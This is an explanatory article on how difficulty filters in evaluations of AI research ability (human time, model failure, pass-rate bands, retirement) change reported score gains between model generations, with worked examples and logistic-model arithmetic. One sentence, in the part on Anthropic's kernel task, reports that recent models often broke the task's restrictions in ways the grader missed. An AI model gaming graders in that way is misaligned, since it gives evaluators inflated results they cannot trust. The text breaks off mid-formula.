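# Difficulty filtering in evaluations of AI research ability, and what it does to score gains between model generations

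## What is difficulty filtering in an AI research evaluation?

An AI research evaluation is a set of tasks that tests whether a model can do AI research, such as finding the fault in a failed experiment, training a model to a target accuracy or making training code run faster. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own task sets on new models, and universities, companies and independent evaluators publish others. The people who build these sets rarely keep every candidate task. A difficulty filter is a rule that keeps or drops tasks according to their judged difficulty, and the tasks it keeps are the hard subset.

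A score on the hard subset is an average over the tasks that remain after filtering, so it depends on the filtering rule as well as the model. So does a score gain, which is the newer model's score minus the older model's, in percentage points. To interpret a four-point gain on "hard" AI research tasks, a reader needs to know who called the tasks hard and on what grounds.

### The parts of an evaluation

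*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. One task uses short arithmetic word problems. The model under test has to write code that trains and checks a second model, run that second model on 300 test problems, and submit a file of its answers. The model under test may not answer the problems itself.

For this task, the model gets a closed-off workspace with the data and one GPU (a chip used to train AI models), and has 24 hours to finish. A scaffold, which is ordinary software, lets the model run its code, look at the result and try again. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. The grader is a short script that compares the agent's file with the correct answers, which the agent never sees. Two runs of the same agent can end very differently, so Lupidi and colleagues made at least ten attempts at every task. *Beyond Final Scores*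 (2026), which compared seven models on 36 AI research and development tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, used only three attempts per model and task, for a total of 756 runs.

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, on one task or averaged over a set. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at one task and one of five at another, its pass rates are 60% and 20%, and its pass rate across both is 40%.

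Many AI research tasks have no natural "pass". A training run ends with an accuracy or a speed, and someone has to decide how much is enough. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a set of 48 tasks in computer science research and development, removes a paper's contribution from the paper's own code and uses the deleted code as the passing threshold for the agent. Lupidi and colleagues set no threshold and instead report results on a scale where 0 is the worst result that any agent obtained and 1 is the best published human result. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine learning research tasks from September 2026, also uses a scale, on which a strong reference solution typically earns 0.5. Any AI research evaluation that reports a pass rate therefore already includes one decision about difficulty, where to set the threshold, before any filter is applied.

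### Why developers run them, and why they want hard tasks

Much of the interest in these evaluations comes from developers' safety frameworks. In these documents, a company names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would call for stronger safeguards, and commits to testing its models against them. AI research is an obvious candidate for a threshold because a model that did it well could help build its successor.

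OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes in some detail how a task set can affect a risk assessment. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a risk category called model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of its "medium" level. OpenAI tracked this ability partly with SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects, and found that some of the tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI worried that the set made models look weaker than they were. Underestimating ability is a problem in a threshold test because a model can cross the threshold while its score stays low.

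An overly easy task set also leaves open whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to carry out a week of a researcher's work. A model that succeeds at two hundred ten-minute tasks may or may not be able to do that, and testing it on two hundred more ten-minute tasks will not settle the question. OpenAI drew this conclusion in 2024, when it wrote that more capable systems would need more challenging tasks.

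Evaluators also cut tasks to save money. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web use and other fields, spent roughly $40,000 with only one run for each pairing of model and scaffold (Ndzomga, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*). AI research tasks add the cost of training models to the cost of running the agent. Under the terms set by Lupidi and colleagues, testing a single agent takes 4,800 hours of GPU time (20 tasks × 10 attempts × 24 hours). They had originally built about 100 tasks, which would have taken 24,000 hours, and they cut the number mainly to save on GPUs.

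A task that every model solves costs money to run but adds the same amount to every model's score, so it cannot distinguish between models. This is the basic reason to filter such tasks out, and it is a good one, but they can still show whether a new model has become worse at something. Ndzomga, who argues for smaller task sets, recommends returning to the full set from time to time, including at major capability transitions. A new model generation seems to be such a transition, so saving money by filtering is riskiest when people are most interested in score gains.

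### Six tasks and four rules

Four filtering rules are common, and they select different tasks. The table shows six invented tasks, with the time an expert needs for each and one imaginary model's results from five attempts at each. The human-time filter keeps tasks that take an expert at least four hours. The model-failure filter keeps tasks the model never solved. The pass-rate band keeps tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. Retirement drops tasks the model always solves.

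| Task | Expert time | Model's successes | Rules under which it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repair a data loader that crashes | 30 minutes | 5 of 5 | none |
| B. Move training code to a new library | 6 hours | 5 of 5 | human time |
| C. Find out why a training run diverges | 2 hours | 3 of 5 | band, retirement |
| D. Double the speed of a GPU routine | 8 hours | 2 of 5 | human time, band, retirement |
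| E. Notice that test data leaked into training | 1 hour | 0 of 5 | model failure, retirement |
| F. Beat a published training method | 20 hours | 0 of 5 | human time, model failure, retirement |

The model's pass rate across all six tasks is 50%. It is 47% on the tasks that take a person four hours or more, 0% on the tasks the model failed, 50% on the tasks in the band, and 25% on the tasks left after retirement. A report could give any of the last four figures as the model's score on hard tasks. Task E takes a person an hour and the model cannot do it, while task B takes a person most of a day and the model does it every time. Which of the two is harder depends on whether difficulty is measured by human time or by the model's pass rate.

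### Human time

A human-time filter keeps tasks that took skilled people at least a stated time, or that a person estimated would take them that long.

The best documented time estimates are for SWE-bench Verified, which is a software engineering benchmark, not an AI research evaluation. OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. For each task, three of them independently estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the solution. The estimates fell into four classes: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Of the 500 tasks in the final set, 196 are in the lowest class, and OpenAI offers the 45 that take more than an hour as the "hard" subset. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that only three tasks exceed four hours. Keeping only tasks of an hour or more would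 therefore discard 455 of the 500, and raising the minimum to four hours would leave only three.

These times are estimates by annotators who did not do the tasks. The annotators had time to get to know the projects but were not necessarily experts in them. OpenAI asked them to assume an engineer who does find the solution, while noting that a typical engineer would sometimes fail. An estimate of "one to four hours" is therefore a guess at how long a successful attempt takes. It leaves out the chance of failure, which is a large part of what people mean when they call research hard.

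METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, calibrated its 2024 test of AI research ability, RE-Bench, on real attempts by human experts. RE-Bench has seven environments, each a small research engineering problem in training or programming language models. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or about ten per environment. That is 568 hours of expert work for seven tasks, which partly explains why estimates are much more common.

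METR's eight-hour budget lets evaluators compare a model's result with what an expert achieves in a working day on the same problem, but it does not by itself filter tasks. The recorded expert attempts are still the kind of evidence a human-time filter should use. With ten attempts per task, evaluators can see how far experts had come after two hours and after eight, and whether their results agreed, then keep the tasks on which a full day made a difference.

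Human time, even when measured perfectly, is a limited guide to how hard a task is for a model, because people and models find different things hard. Task E in the table was meant to show this. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) builds an AI research benchmark, AARRI-Bench, around this mismatch. Researchers wrote its tasks from everyday scenes in AI research, and the tasks are straightforward for human researchers but give agents a lot of trouble. A filter that kept only tasks taking humans at least four hours would presumably remove much of the benchmark, even though its tasks were chosen for being hard for agents.

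### Failure by named models

A model-failure filter keeps tasks that one or more named models failed. No one has to estimate difficulty, and the resulting tasks are sure to be difficult for the models used in the selection, at least at the time of testing.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 exam questions across more than a hundred subjects, applied the rule on a large scale, though it tests academic knowledge and is not an AI research evaluation. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and each question went to several of the strongest models of the time before any human reviewed it. A question with a short, exact answer went forward if the models could not give that answer. A multiple-choice question, which had five or more options, went forward if the models on average did worse than random guessing.

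The second version is a little more lenient than it sounds. Suppose six models answer a question with five options, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If one model is right, the average is 17% and the question stays in, but if two are right, the average is 33% and the question is removed. The organisers needed some allowance like this because lucky guesses would otherwise have eliminated many difficult questions.

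Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers then cut these to the final 2,500. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and encouraged contributors to alter a question, for instance by adding answer options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Because people wrote and revised questions with the models' failures in mind, the set is tied more closely to the weaknesses of those particular models than it would be if the organisers had only filtered a fixed pool of questions.

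Even after filtering, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to noise, since a model can miss a question once and answer it correctly the next time, and they chose to keep such questions. They also warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The same rule is much more expensive to apply to AI research tasks. A model attempts an exam question in minutes at most, but a research task can take it a day. To be fairly sure that a model cannot do a task, rather than had one bad run, a developer has to pay for several of these day-long runs per task. Developers may be tempted to filter on a single attempt instead, but then tasks like C and D in the table, which the model solves about half the time, can easily be counted as failures.

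### The band

The two rules so far remove tasks from only one end of the difficulty range. A band filter removes them from both ends, using the results of models that have already been tested. It drops the tasks that all of those models solved and the tasks that none of them solved. Stricter versions also drop tasks that nearly all or almost none of the models solved.

Ndzomga's version keeps tasks on which earlier agents had a pass rate between 30% and 70%. The reasoning comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that designers of school examinations use. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, then under the simplest model the information that one attempt gives about the agent's ability is

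*p* × (1 − *p*).

The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It is still 0.21 at the edges of the band, 0.3 and 0.7, but falls to 0.09 at 0.9. It is zero at 0 and 1, because an attempt provides no information when its outcome is certain beforehand.

Across eight agent benchmarks, the band filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks and kept the agents in very nearly the right order. Most of these benchmarks test coding, web use or general assistance, which are some distance from AI research. Ndzomga also tried to predict each agent's full score from a subset of tasks. The predictions became much worse when new agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, even though the ranking held up. Ndzomga recommends the band filter for finding out which of two agents is better, but it is less reliable for measuring the size of a score gain.

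The rule can also leave too few tasks. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fell in the 30–70% range, so Ndzomga left the benchmark out of the main results.

Milder versions remove tasks from only one end of the difficulty range. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), another benchmark outside AI research, drops a category of health care tasks if every agent passes every task in it, but keeps an individual task that all agents pass if other tasks in the category are harder.

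The two ends of the band do not deserve the same treatment, I think one may fairly say, whatever the formula gives.

Tasks that every model solves today will almost certainly stay solved, and only tasks that no model solves can show that the next generation can do something new. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of tasks that agents carry out in a computer's command line, makes the related point that a frontier benchmark is useful only if it leaves room for progress. When evaluators still remove unsolved tasks, it is usually because they suspect that some are broken, meaning that the tasks cannot be solved as set or that their graders reject correct solutions. Of 125 tasks that every agent failed, the same study could certify 78 as candidates for being truly unsolved.

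*FrontierCS 2* includes in its results the 16 of its 48 tasks that no agent passes. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 58% of its runs. With one run per task, that is about 28 tasks. If the 16 unsolved tasks were dropped, the same 28 successes would give a pass rate of about 88%, and the benchmark would look nearly solved.

### Retirement of saturated tasks

The last of the four rules applies over time. A task set is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. The maintainers then replace the tasks that have become too easy with harder ones. They judge when to do this from accumulated results, and seldom set a numerical threshold in advance.

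Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how a whole family of tests became saturated. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was useful for a long time before models saturated it. Epoch AI suggests several ways to make harder sets, and one that applies directly to AI research is to use optimisation tasks. Scores on these tasks can exceed a human expert's, so a task need not be retired merely because a model has caught up with people. One example is PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can carry out the later stages of training another model. The best result when Epoch AI wrote was 51.1%.

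Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, go further and question whether retiring tasks is the right remedy. They study benchmarks for data science and machine learning agents, such as MLE-bench, in which a task yields a quantity like a contest score or a speedup. They rescored the released runs of eight agent benchmarks and argue that much of the apparent saturation comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. In a new run of Terminal-Bench tasks, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests discarded. If they are right, a finer grader could still have separated the models on some retired tasks. The argument is strongest for tasks with a measurable result, which many AI research tasks have. It applies less to a task like E in the table, where the agent either notices the leak or doesn't.

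Maintainers also retire task sets for reasons other than saturation. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and models trained on them were more likely to pass the benchmark's underspecified tests. Rising scores had therefore come to reflect exposure to the problems. Removing a task for this reason is not difficulty filtering, even if most models now solve it.

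How well scores can be compared across a revision depends on which tasks the maintainers keep. Tasks kept unchanged are called anchor tasks, and they can be used to link scores on the old set with scores on the new one. If the maintainers replace every task at once, a model's 80% on the old version cannot be compared with its successor's 45% on the new one.

### Filters for quality and for grading

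Most task sets also pass through filters that are not meant to select for difficulty. A quality filter drops tasks that are vague, unfair or faulty, and a grading filter drops tasks whose results a program cannot check. Both can change the difficulty of a set considerably, so they are easy to confuse with difficulty filtering.

SWE-bench Verified is mainly the product of a quality filter. Annotators rated the severity of defects in each problem description and each set of tests from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three annotators gave a 2 or a 3, or reported another major defect. This removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, taking as many as it could of those estimated to take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random from the shorter ones.

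The finished set was easier than the original, despite that preference for long tasks. About 377 of the original 1,699 tasks (22.2%) had estimates of an hour or more, and only 45 of these made it into the final set. If no other long tasks survived the filter, which selected only for quality, then about one in eight long tasks passed, compared with more than one in three short ones. Long tasks may be harder to specify properly, or annotators may give longer estimates when a description is vague.

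GPT-4o's score doubled, from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the verified one, and a shift towards easier tasks could have produced some of that gain. To check, OpenAI compared pass rates within each time class, which a change in the mix of classes alone would not affect. Pass rates had risen within the classes, most clearly in the two easiest, which have the most tasks. One would expect this result from removing impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

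Grading filters exclude a different set of tasks, those that are hard to grade automatically. Phan and colleagues required short, easily verifiable answers so that grading could be automatic, and they prohibited open-ended questions. This excludes relatively little from a set of exam questions, but it could exclude much of AI research, because a script has no answer key for choosing a promising question or judging whether a surprising result is worth another month of work. Epoch AI remarks that tasks of real-world relevance often lack short right-or-wrong answers, even when they consist mostly of reasoning. One cannot tell from the remaining tasks whether the excluded ones would be harder or easier for models.

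### The rules that AI research benchmarks state

Explicit difficulty rules are less common in published AI research benchmarks than in the exam and coding sets above. AARRI-Bench comes closest. It is intended to contain tasks that are easy for researchers and hard for agents, but it gives no time limit or pass rate. Bespoke Labs states no difficulty filter for the 29 tasks of AutoResearchExam.

*ResearchGym* (2026) selected its tasks almost entirely for feasibility. It started from award-winning papers and used language models to extract the key facts of each. It then excluded surveys, theoretical work, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than one modest GPU with 24 GB of memory. Human reviewers chose five tasks, with 39 sub-tasks in total, from the remaining 90 papers. *ResearchGym* set the computing limit to reduce cost, but the limit may well also act as a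 difficulty filter, since it rules out the large experiments that take a research team the longest.

AIRS-Bench used difficulty to make its final 20 tasks representative of a larger pool, rather than harder than it. Lupidi and colleagues say they prioritized unsaturated problems when they assembled the original pool of about 100 tasks, which favours difficult tasks but sets no numerical cutoff. They then ranked the pool by the average score of 14 agents and divided it into four bands of about 25 tasks: easy, medium, hard and expert. Next, they searched by computer for the 20 tasks on which each agent's average would be as close as possible to its average on the full pool. The best selection had four easy tasks, seven medium, five hard and four expert. On a scale where 1 is the best published human result, the typical difference between an agent's two averages was 0.004, and none exceeded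 0.02.

This is sampling by difficulty. A difficulty filter in the sense of the four rules would have kept only the hard and expert bands and dropped the rest. Either method could have saved the same GPU time, but with sampling, an agent's result on the 20 tasks still represents its result on the 100. This may not hold for later agents. Lupidi and colleagues matched the subset to agents built on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Ndzomga's results on other benchmarks suggest that such score predictions weaken when the agents change.

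## How does filtering change the gap between two models' scores?

Lupidi and colleagues picked their 20 tasks so that each agent's average score would barely change. A difficulty filter does change the averages, and rarely by the same amount for two models, so it usually changes the gap between them too.

Suppose an evaluator runs an older and a newer model on the same *n* tasks. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ be the older model's pass rates on those tasks and *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ the newer model's. Each model's score is the average of its pass rates, so the score gain is

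(*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ)/*n* − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* = [(*q*₁ − *p*₁) + … + (*q*ₙ − *p*ₙ)]/*n*.

The right-hand side is the average change in pass rate over the tasks in the set. Filtering changes which tasks are in the set, so the gain can double or halve even when both models stay the same.

The identity also holds when tasks carry unequal weights, and dropping a task is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an internal suite of AI research tasks in which Anthropic weights each task by its quality and by how well it covers important research skills.

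### A hundred invented tasks

In a hypothetical example, a set of 100 tasks has 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks. The tasks within each group are alike, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Tasks | Older model | Newer model | Change | Contribution to the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| Medium | 30 | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 9.0 points |
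| Hard | 10 | 0% | 10% | 10 points | 1.0 point |
| All | 100 | 69% | 80.8% | 11.8 points | 11.8 points |

About three quarters of the 11.8-point gain comes from the medium tasks, and one point comes from the hard tasks. The newer model has mostly not learned to do the hard tasks, which readers can't tell from the overall gain alone.

If the evaluator drops the easy tasks, 40 remain. The older model scores 30% on them and the newer one 55%, a gain of 25 points. The gain is 30 points on the medium tasks alone and 10 on the hard tasks alone. If the evaluator instead drops only the hard tasks, perhaps suspecting that some are broken, the gain is 12 points, almost the same as on the full set.

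The identity implies that removing tasks whose pass rates changed by less than the average raises the gain, and removing tasks that changed by more lowers it. The easy tasks' pass rates rose by only 3 points, which was less than the average, so removing them raised the gain. If the removed tasks' pass rates did not change at all, removing a share *f* of the set multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − *f*). Removing 60% of the tasks would then make any gain two and a half times as large.

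A task from another of Anthropic's internal AI research suites shows how much a real gain can depend on the mix of easy and hard tests. The model must write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for an unusual new programming language. The grader then runs basic and advanced tests. Anthropic reports that from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the mean pass rate rose from 75.6% to 81.7% on the basic tests and from 8.33% to 29.7% on the advanced tests, gains of about 6 and 21 points. The overall gain would be 13.7 points with equal numbers of basic and advanced tests, and 7.6 points with nine basic tests for every advanced one. These are test cases within one task, but averaging across tasks works the same way.

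### Comparing scores from different versions of a set

Suppose a developer tests the older model on all 100 tasks, retires the easy ones, and a year later tests the newer model on the remaining 40. The published scores are 69% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. A reader comparing them sees a decline of 14 percentage points, although the newer model is better on every group of tasks.

Adding and subtracting the older model's score on the filtered set shows where the decline comes from:

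55 − 69 = (55 − 30) + (30 − 69) = 25 − 39.

The 25 is the newer model's gain on the same 40 tasks. The −39 is the change in the older model's score from the full set to the filtered one, so it doesn't reflect progress. Separating the two requires the older model's score on the filtered tasks, from either a new run or existing results, and the published 69% can't substitute for it.

The mistake can also make a model look better than it is. When OpenAI moved from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's score doubled with no change to the model. If OpenAI had released a new model at the same time and tested it only on the verified set, much of the apparent gain would have come from the change of tasks.

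Even a small change to the problem set can matter when the gain between models is small. Anthropic tracked performance on the "hard" software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified to judge whether its models were approaching an AI research threshold. Its earlier system cards used 42 of these problems. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used 45, and the model solved an average of 20.4 of them, or 45.3%. In that model's system card, Anthropic compares this result with Claude Opus 4.1's 18.4 out of 42, or 43.8%, and notes that the denominators differ.

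Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 20.4 of 45 problems, or 45.3%, which is 1.5 points above the earlier model's 43.8% on 42 problems. Suppose the 45 include all of the original 42. If Sonnet 4.5 never solved any of the three added problems, it solved 20.4 of the original 42, or 48.6%, a gain of 4.8 points. If it solved all three every time, it solved only 17.4 of the original 42, or 41.4%, a loss of 2.4 points. The three added problems therefore make it unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 improved on the original set. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often Sonnet 4.5 solved each problem.

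The same problem arises whenever evaluators define "hard" relative to whatever tasks they have. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark outside AI research, includes 100 sentences per language, chosen from roughly 110 to 140 candidates mainly by how many of five test models got each one wrong. *M-GATE* warns that its scores reflect each language's most difficult items rather than a fixed level of difficulty shared across languages. A developer who keeps the hardest tenth of a new task pool every year has a similar problem, because this year's hardest tenth may be harder or easier than last year's.

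Keeping an old version in use avoids part of the problem. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how many words of reasoning models need to reach an answer, uses a band filter. It allows for refreshed versions but keeps version 1.0 as the fixed point for comparisons over time. Reporting the parts of a set separately also helps. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped two of the three variants of a task about speeding up a kernel, a small routine that a computer runs many times during training. Recent models had saturated both variants and often broke the restrictions on them in ways the grader failed to catch. Earlier cards had reported each variant separately, so readers can still compare models on the remaining "hard" variant, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had published only an average of the three.

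### Floors and ceilings

In the invented example, the medium tasks changed most. This is a common pattern, and a simple model of how pass rates depend on ability explains it. Give each model a number for its ability and each task a number for its difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic model then sets

pass rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))),

where exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the pass rate is 50%. As ability rises further above difficulty, the pass rate approaches 100% without reaching it, and in the other direction it approaches 0%.

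Chess ratings use the same curve. One unit in the formula above corresponds to about 174 chess rating points, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 73%. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of rating to AI evaluation by treating each test case as an opponent that a model beats by solving it.

The effect of one unit of ability is easier to calculate using odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A pass rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so one more unit raises the odds to 2.72 to 19, or a pass rate of 12.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting pass rates.

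| Pass rate before | Pass rate after one more unit of ability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 points |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

The improvement in ability is the same in every row, yet the gain ranges from less than one point to 23. Gains are smaller when scores are low, because most tasks remain too hard (a floor effect), and when scores are high, because there is little left to gain (a ceiling effect). A gain of six or seven points can therefore reflect a small improvement measured on a well-matched set or a large one measured on a set that was much too hard or much too easy.

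*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a curve of this shape to whole benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its example of the floor is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and its far more capable successor GPT-2 would both score zero on it, so their scores would not show that GPT-2 is better. Its example of the ceiling is WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both ace it, so their scores would not show that o3 is better.

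A set can show these effects even when the model scores near 50%. If half the tasks start at a pass rate of 5% and the other half at 90%, the model scores 47.5%. One more unit of ability adds only 6.8 points, because no single task has a pass rate near 50%, where added ability raises it most. Ho and colleagues allow for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, which depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty.

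On this curve, a small improvement in ability raises a task's pass rate *p* by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times the improvement. Ndzomga's band filter is based on this quantity, so it keeps the tasks whose pass rates move most and tends to produce larger gains than the full set would. Such a gain is therefore not a reliable estimate of the typical gain on AI research tasks. A band can also be too narrow. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 15 filtering rules for testing language models, and the narrowest left too few items for a fitted logistic model to predict new results better than a trivial baseline.

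### The same gains on another scale

If the logistic model holds, a model's log-odds of success on a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. Subtracting the older model's log-odds from the newer model's on the same task therefore cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this cancellation to compare a model's knowledge across languages, based on its answers to translations of the same questions.

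In the example of 100 tasks, the score on medium tasks rose from 40% to 70%, or 1.25 units, and the score on easy tasks rose from 95% to 98%, or 0.95 units. The 30-point and 3-point gains therefore suggest fairly similar improvements in ability.

The gain on the hard tasks can't be calculated directly in log-odds, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. But a measured 0% rarely means that success is impossible. If the older model's true pass rate on those tasks were 3%, the rise to 10% would be 1.28 units, in line with the other two groups. An evaluator who tried each of the ten hard tasks once would still see no successes about 74% of the time. So the three gains of 3, 30 and 10 points could all come from a roughly uniform improvement, with no special progress on hard tasks.

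Published scores sometimes fit this pattern. *SWE-bench*, a web page of notes on the software engineering benchmarks of that name, lists Anthropic's results for its models Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Claude Mythos Preview. On SWE-bench Verified the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, a gain of 13.1 points. On a variant with screenshots in the bug reports it rose from 27.1% to 59.0%, a gain of 31.9 points. In log-odds the two gains are nearly equal, at 1.30 and 1.35 units. The log-odds gains on two other variants are smaller, at 1.12 units on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, and 0.67 on a variant in nine programming languages. Difficulty seems to explain much, but not all, of the variation in point gains, which range from 9.5 to 31.9.

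*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) replaces the percentage score with an estimate of ability, partly in the hope of delaying saturation. These estimates require question difficulties fitted to many models' results, and their accuracy depends on how well the underlying logistic model describes those results.

### What the logistic model assumes

In the formula above, the curve is equally steep for every task. On some real tasks, a little more ability may raise the pass rate sharply, while on others luck plays a large part and it rises slowly. A common extension multiplies ability minus difficulty by a slope that varies from task to task. Starting from a 50% pass rate, one unit of ability adds 38 percentage points on a task with a slope of 2 and only 12 on a task with a slope of 0.5. Two hard subsets with the same starting score could then show very different gains for the same improvement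 in ability.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the two versions on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Letting the slopes vary improved the fit in every language. Extra freedom tends to improve the fit to the same data anyway, so this is only moderate evidence against equal slopes. I know of no reason to expect AI research tasks to be more uniform than school mathematics.

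The formula also lets pass rates fall to zero, but on a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing alone succeeds a quarter of the time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses a version of the formula with a guessing floor. With a floor of 25%, one unit of ability from the middle of the curve adds about 17 percentage points instead of 23. Lucky guesses matter less on most AI research tasks, which require the agent to submit working code or a trained model. Broken tasks are the more likely problem there, because no model can pass them and they keep the maximum score below 100%. If one task in ten is broken, every gain on the full set is a tenth smaller than on the working tasks alone.

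### When the gap changes sign

The most important assumption in comparing two models is that a single number can describe ability. It implies that the more capable model has the higher pass rate on every task. Every change in the averaging identity is then positive, and so is the average change over any selection of tasks. Under this assumption, a filter could make the newer model's lead look large or small but could never reverse it.

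Real models have uneven strengths, so the choice of tasks can decide which one scores higher. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture a model's capabilities, but they use one because it is simple. Their fitted curve underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Google's Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Google and Anthropic optimize for different skills.

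Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed the results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning questions. Two models of the same size, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug at a kind of logic puzzle, so if a benchmark kept only one of these question types, which model scored higher would depend on the type it kept.

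Another pair of models differed by four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One model was about 30 percentage points ahead on the questions whose correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead on those whose correct option was C. A difficulty filter could accidentally come close to selecting questions by answer letter if the models used for filtering favoured one letter.

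Successive models from one developer can show the same unevenness. On the compiler task, Anthropic reported pass rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 93.7% on the basic tests and 69.37% on the complex ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 98.2% and 65.83%. The newer model gained 4.5 points on the basic tests and lost 3.5 on the complex ones. The combined score would fall if complex tests made up more than about 56% of the total, and rise otherwise. The drop on the complex tests may be due to chance, since Anthropic ran each evaluation 30 times and, for most evaluations, reported only the best result. If the drop is real, a single number for each model's ability can't account for both changes.

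The most systematic evidence comes from older models and from subjects other than AI research. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked 55 language models on subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. On Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs, four subsets that each left out one of the five tasks produced three different winners, one of which was not in the top three on the full benchmark.

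Dehghani and colleagues did not select tasks by difficulty, and many of their models were variations on one design, which probably made it easy for the top models to swap places. But they describe a mechanism that applies directly to hard subsets. Because scores have a maximum, a plain average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement. Removing saturated tasks strengthens this effect, so whatever skills the remaining tasks happen to require will count for more in the comparison.

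In Ndzomga's results on agent benchmarks, by contrast, the band filter barely changed the order of the agents. The two findings are compatible because an agent that is well ahead on most tasks will stay ahead on almost any selection of them, while two nearly level models can change places when a few tasks are removed. When the gain between model generations is small, the choice of tasks can therefore affect its sign as well as its size.

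## Does keeping the tasks one model fails distort its comparison with the next?

The calculations so far took each model's pass rates as known. In practice an evaluator estimates them from a few attempts per task, and a model-failure filter uses those same attempts to decide which tasks to keep. This can create a score gain between two models of equal ability.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The evaluator runs it once on each task, and it fails about 50. The evaluator keeps those 50 and records the model's score on them as 0%. If the same model attempts them again, it will score about 50%, because its chance of solving each task hasn't changed. A new model of the same ability would also score about 50%, which would look like a gain of about 50 points over the recorded 0%.

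The tasks stayed in the set because the model failed them by chance, and there is no reason to expect the same bad luck if it tries them again.

The effect is smaller when the pool also contains tasks that the model can never solve. Suppose the model solves 50 tasks half the time and never solves another 50. If the evaluator keeps the tasks that the model fails on one attempt, about 25 of the first group remain, along with all of the second. On a rerun, the model solves about 12.5 of these 75 tasks, or 17%. If the evaluator instead keeps only tasks that the model failed four times out of four, each task in the first group has a 1 in 16 chance of staying. About three of them remain in a pool of 53, and the model scores about 3% on a rerun.

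In general, a task with pass rate *p* survives *k* attempts without a success with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The expected score on a rerun is therefore roughly

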